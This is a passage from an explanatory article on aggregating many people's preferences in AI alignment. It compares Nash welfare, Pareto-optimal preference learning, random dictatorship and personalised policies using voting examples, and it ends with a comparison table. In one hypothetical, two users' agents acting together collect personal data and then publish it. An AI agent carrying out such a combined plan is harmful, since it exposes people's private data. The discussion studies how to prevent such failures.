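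The same problem can arise without randomness. If each of the three voters' proposals is a separate prompt, "yes" wins each by two votes to one, and a maximal lottery for each prompt produces YYY. Nash learning compares policies by averaging their results over prompts, so the comparison does not reflect that everyone would prefer NNN.

*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives a method for limiting how often an agent takes a Pareto-dominated action. The method records which party (a person or group) made each comparison. In every situation, it gives the parties equal weight and finds a lottery over actions that does well even if the estimated preferences are somewhat wrong. If each party's preferences are transitive, the probability of any Pareto-dominated action stays below a limit that shrinks with more data. Halving the limit takes about sixteen times as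 many comparisons.

This protection covers single actions but not complete policies. Each of the three proposals has at least one voter who wants "yes", so no single "yes" is dominated, but the complete policy YYY is dominated.

### Keeping different preferences apart

Zhong and colleagues also have a method that estimates a separate reward function for each party, while learning from all the parties which features matter. It then picks the policy with the highest *Nash welfare*, the geometric mean of the parties' rewards. They use an example with two equal groups to explain why the method needs party labels. One group ranks three answers A, B, C, the other ranks them C, B, A, and each values its favourite at 1, B at ½ and its least favourite at 0. When the groups' comparisons are pooled, every pair of answers ties, so the data don't show that B is the compromise. With separate rewards, B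 has a Nash welfare of ½, while A and C have 0.

With enough data, the chosen policy is nearly undominated, meaning no other non-random policy could help one party by more than a small percentage without hurting another. In a simulation with 24 parties in three clusters, methods that pooled the comparisons stayed well short of the best Nash welfare even as data grew. However, adding a constant to one party's rewards can change which policy is chosen. If a party represents a large group, the original problem also recurs within it, because somebody has to combine its members' labels.

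Sometimes developers don't know who belongs to which group. *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes a search for a set of policies that includes a good one for each hidden group. The search starts with many random candidates and puts the recorded preferences in a random order. It keeps the candidates that satisfy the first preference, then those that also satisfy the second, and so on, skipping any preference that no remaining candidate satisfies. The survivor goes into the next round with small random changes, and new random orders favour different groups.

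They prove that, if the labels contain no errors, each group's best policy is Pareto-optimal with respect to the recorded preferences. Such a policy can still be worse for every annotator than another policy. Suppose the data contained only A's preference for collecting personal data and B's preference for publishing. "Collect, then publish" would be the only plan that satisfied both labels, so the selection process would keep it, although both annotators rank it last. The method can find good policies for hidden groups, but developers still have to check the other policies in the set and decide who gets which one.

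### Following one person at random

*Random dictatorship* draws one person, with probabilities fixed in advance, and adopts that person's favourite policy, so at least one person endorses it. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that nobody gains by lying, because a person's report matters only if that person is drawn.

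The drawback of random dictatorship is that it never selects a compromise. Each of the three voters gets 5 from their own favourite outcome and 1 from each of the others' favourites, so a random draw is worth 7/3, about 2.3, to each voter on average. That is better than the 2 they get from YYY, but all three would rather have NNN, which is worth 3 and is nobody's favourite. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that there is no limit to how much average reward random dictatorship can lose. The worst cases involve a few people with very strong preferences and a large majority with weak opposing ones.

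They also show that drawing one person for all questions gives everyone the same expected reward as drawing a new person for each question, provided the questions are separate and their rewards add up. The two methods are not equivalent for linked steps, such as those of preparing the report, where only drawing a new person at each step can lead the agent to publish personal data.

Ordinary RLHF is closer to random dictatorship than it looks. Wojtowicz and colleagues consider a linear reward model trained on questions that match those it is used on. If the system picks each answer with the probability implied by the model's scores, each person's expected reward is the same as if the system copied a randomly drawn annotator on each question.

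Their alternative is to maximise average reward while guaranteeing everyone a minimum, which in effect gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below it. They estimated the preferences of 2,387 annotators from their choices between chatbot answers. Some people did worse under each of three other methods (maximising average reward alone, pooled RLHF and random dictatorship) than if the system had chosen between answers at random. Guaranteeing a minimum could prevent this, but higher minimums reduced average reward more. These results are based on estimated preferences rather than people's judgements of a finished chatbot.

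### Giving people different policies

The three voters don't have to share an outcome when the choice is a chatbot's style, so each could have 5. One user can get answers with sources and a warning, while another gets sources and a follow-up question. Halpern and colleagues describe several ways to personalise answers. Developers can train a reward model for each cluster of annotators, adjust a shared model to each user from a few of that user's choices, or show several answers and let the user pick. Personalisation has risks, such as reinforcing what a user already believes.

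People need one shared policy when they have to live with the same result. A hospital can't give one kidney to two patients, and a company's server either has a port open or doesn't. Shirali and colleagues add cases where the system can't tell which type of user it is serving, and suggest that shared standards of truth or safety may matter more than individual taste.

Separate policies can also combine when agents share an environment. If A's agent collects personal data into a common folder and B's agent publishes everything in that folder, together they carry out "collect, then publish", even though each agent follows a policy its own user endorsed.

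The table compares the methods, assuming the information they use is accurate. "Yes" means the failure is possible, not that it is likely.

| Method | Incoherent? | Unmatched? | Rejected by all? | Pareto-dominated? | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting by volume, with ties settled by total reward | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Each person's rewards, on any scale, and a model of the environment |
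| Highest average reward | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, if every weight is positive | Each person's rewards on a common scale |
| Maximal lottery over complete policies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not the policy drawn, but the lottery can be | Majority comparisons of complete policies |
| Separate lottery for each prompt or step | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Majority comparisons of single actions |
| Highest Nash welfare across parties | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Comparisons labelled by party, and a starting point for each party's rewards |
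| Pareto-optimal preference learning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Comparisons without names or groups |
| Random dictatorship, one draw per run | Only if the person's own policy is | No | No | Not the policy drawn, but the lottery can be | Each person's favourite complete policy |
| A separate policy for each person | Only if the person's own policy is | No | No | Only if the policies affect one another | Each person's own preferences |
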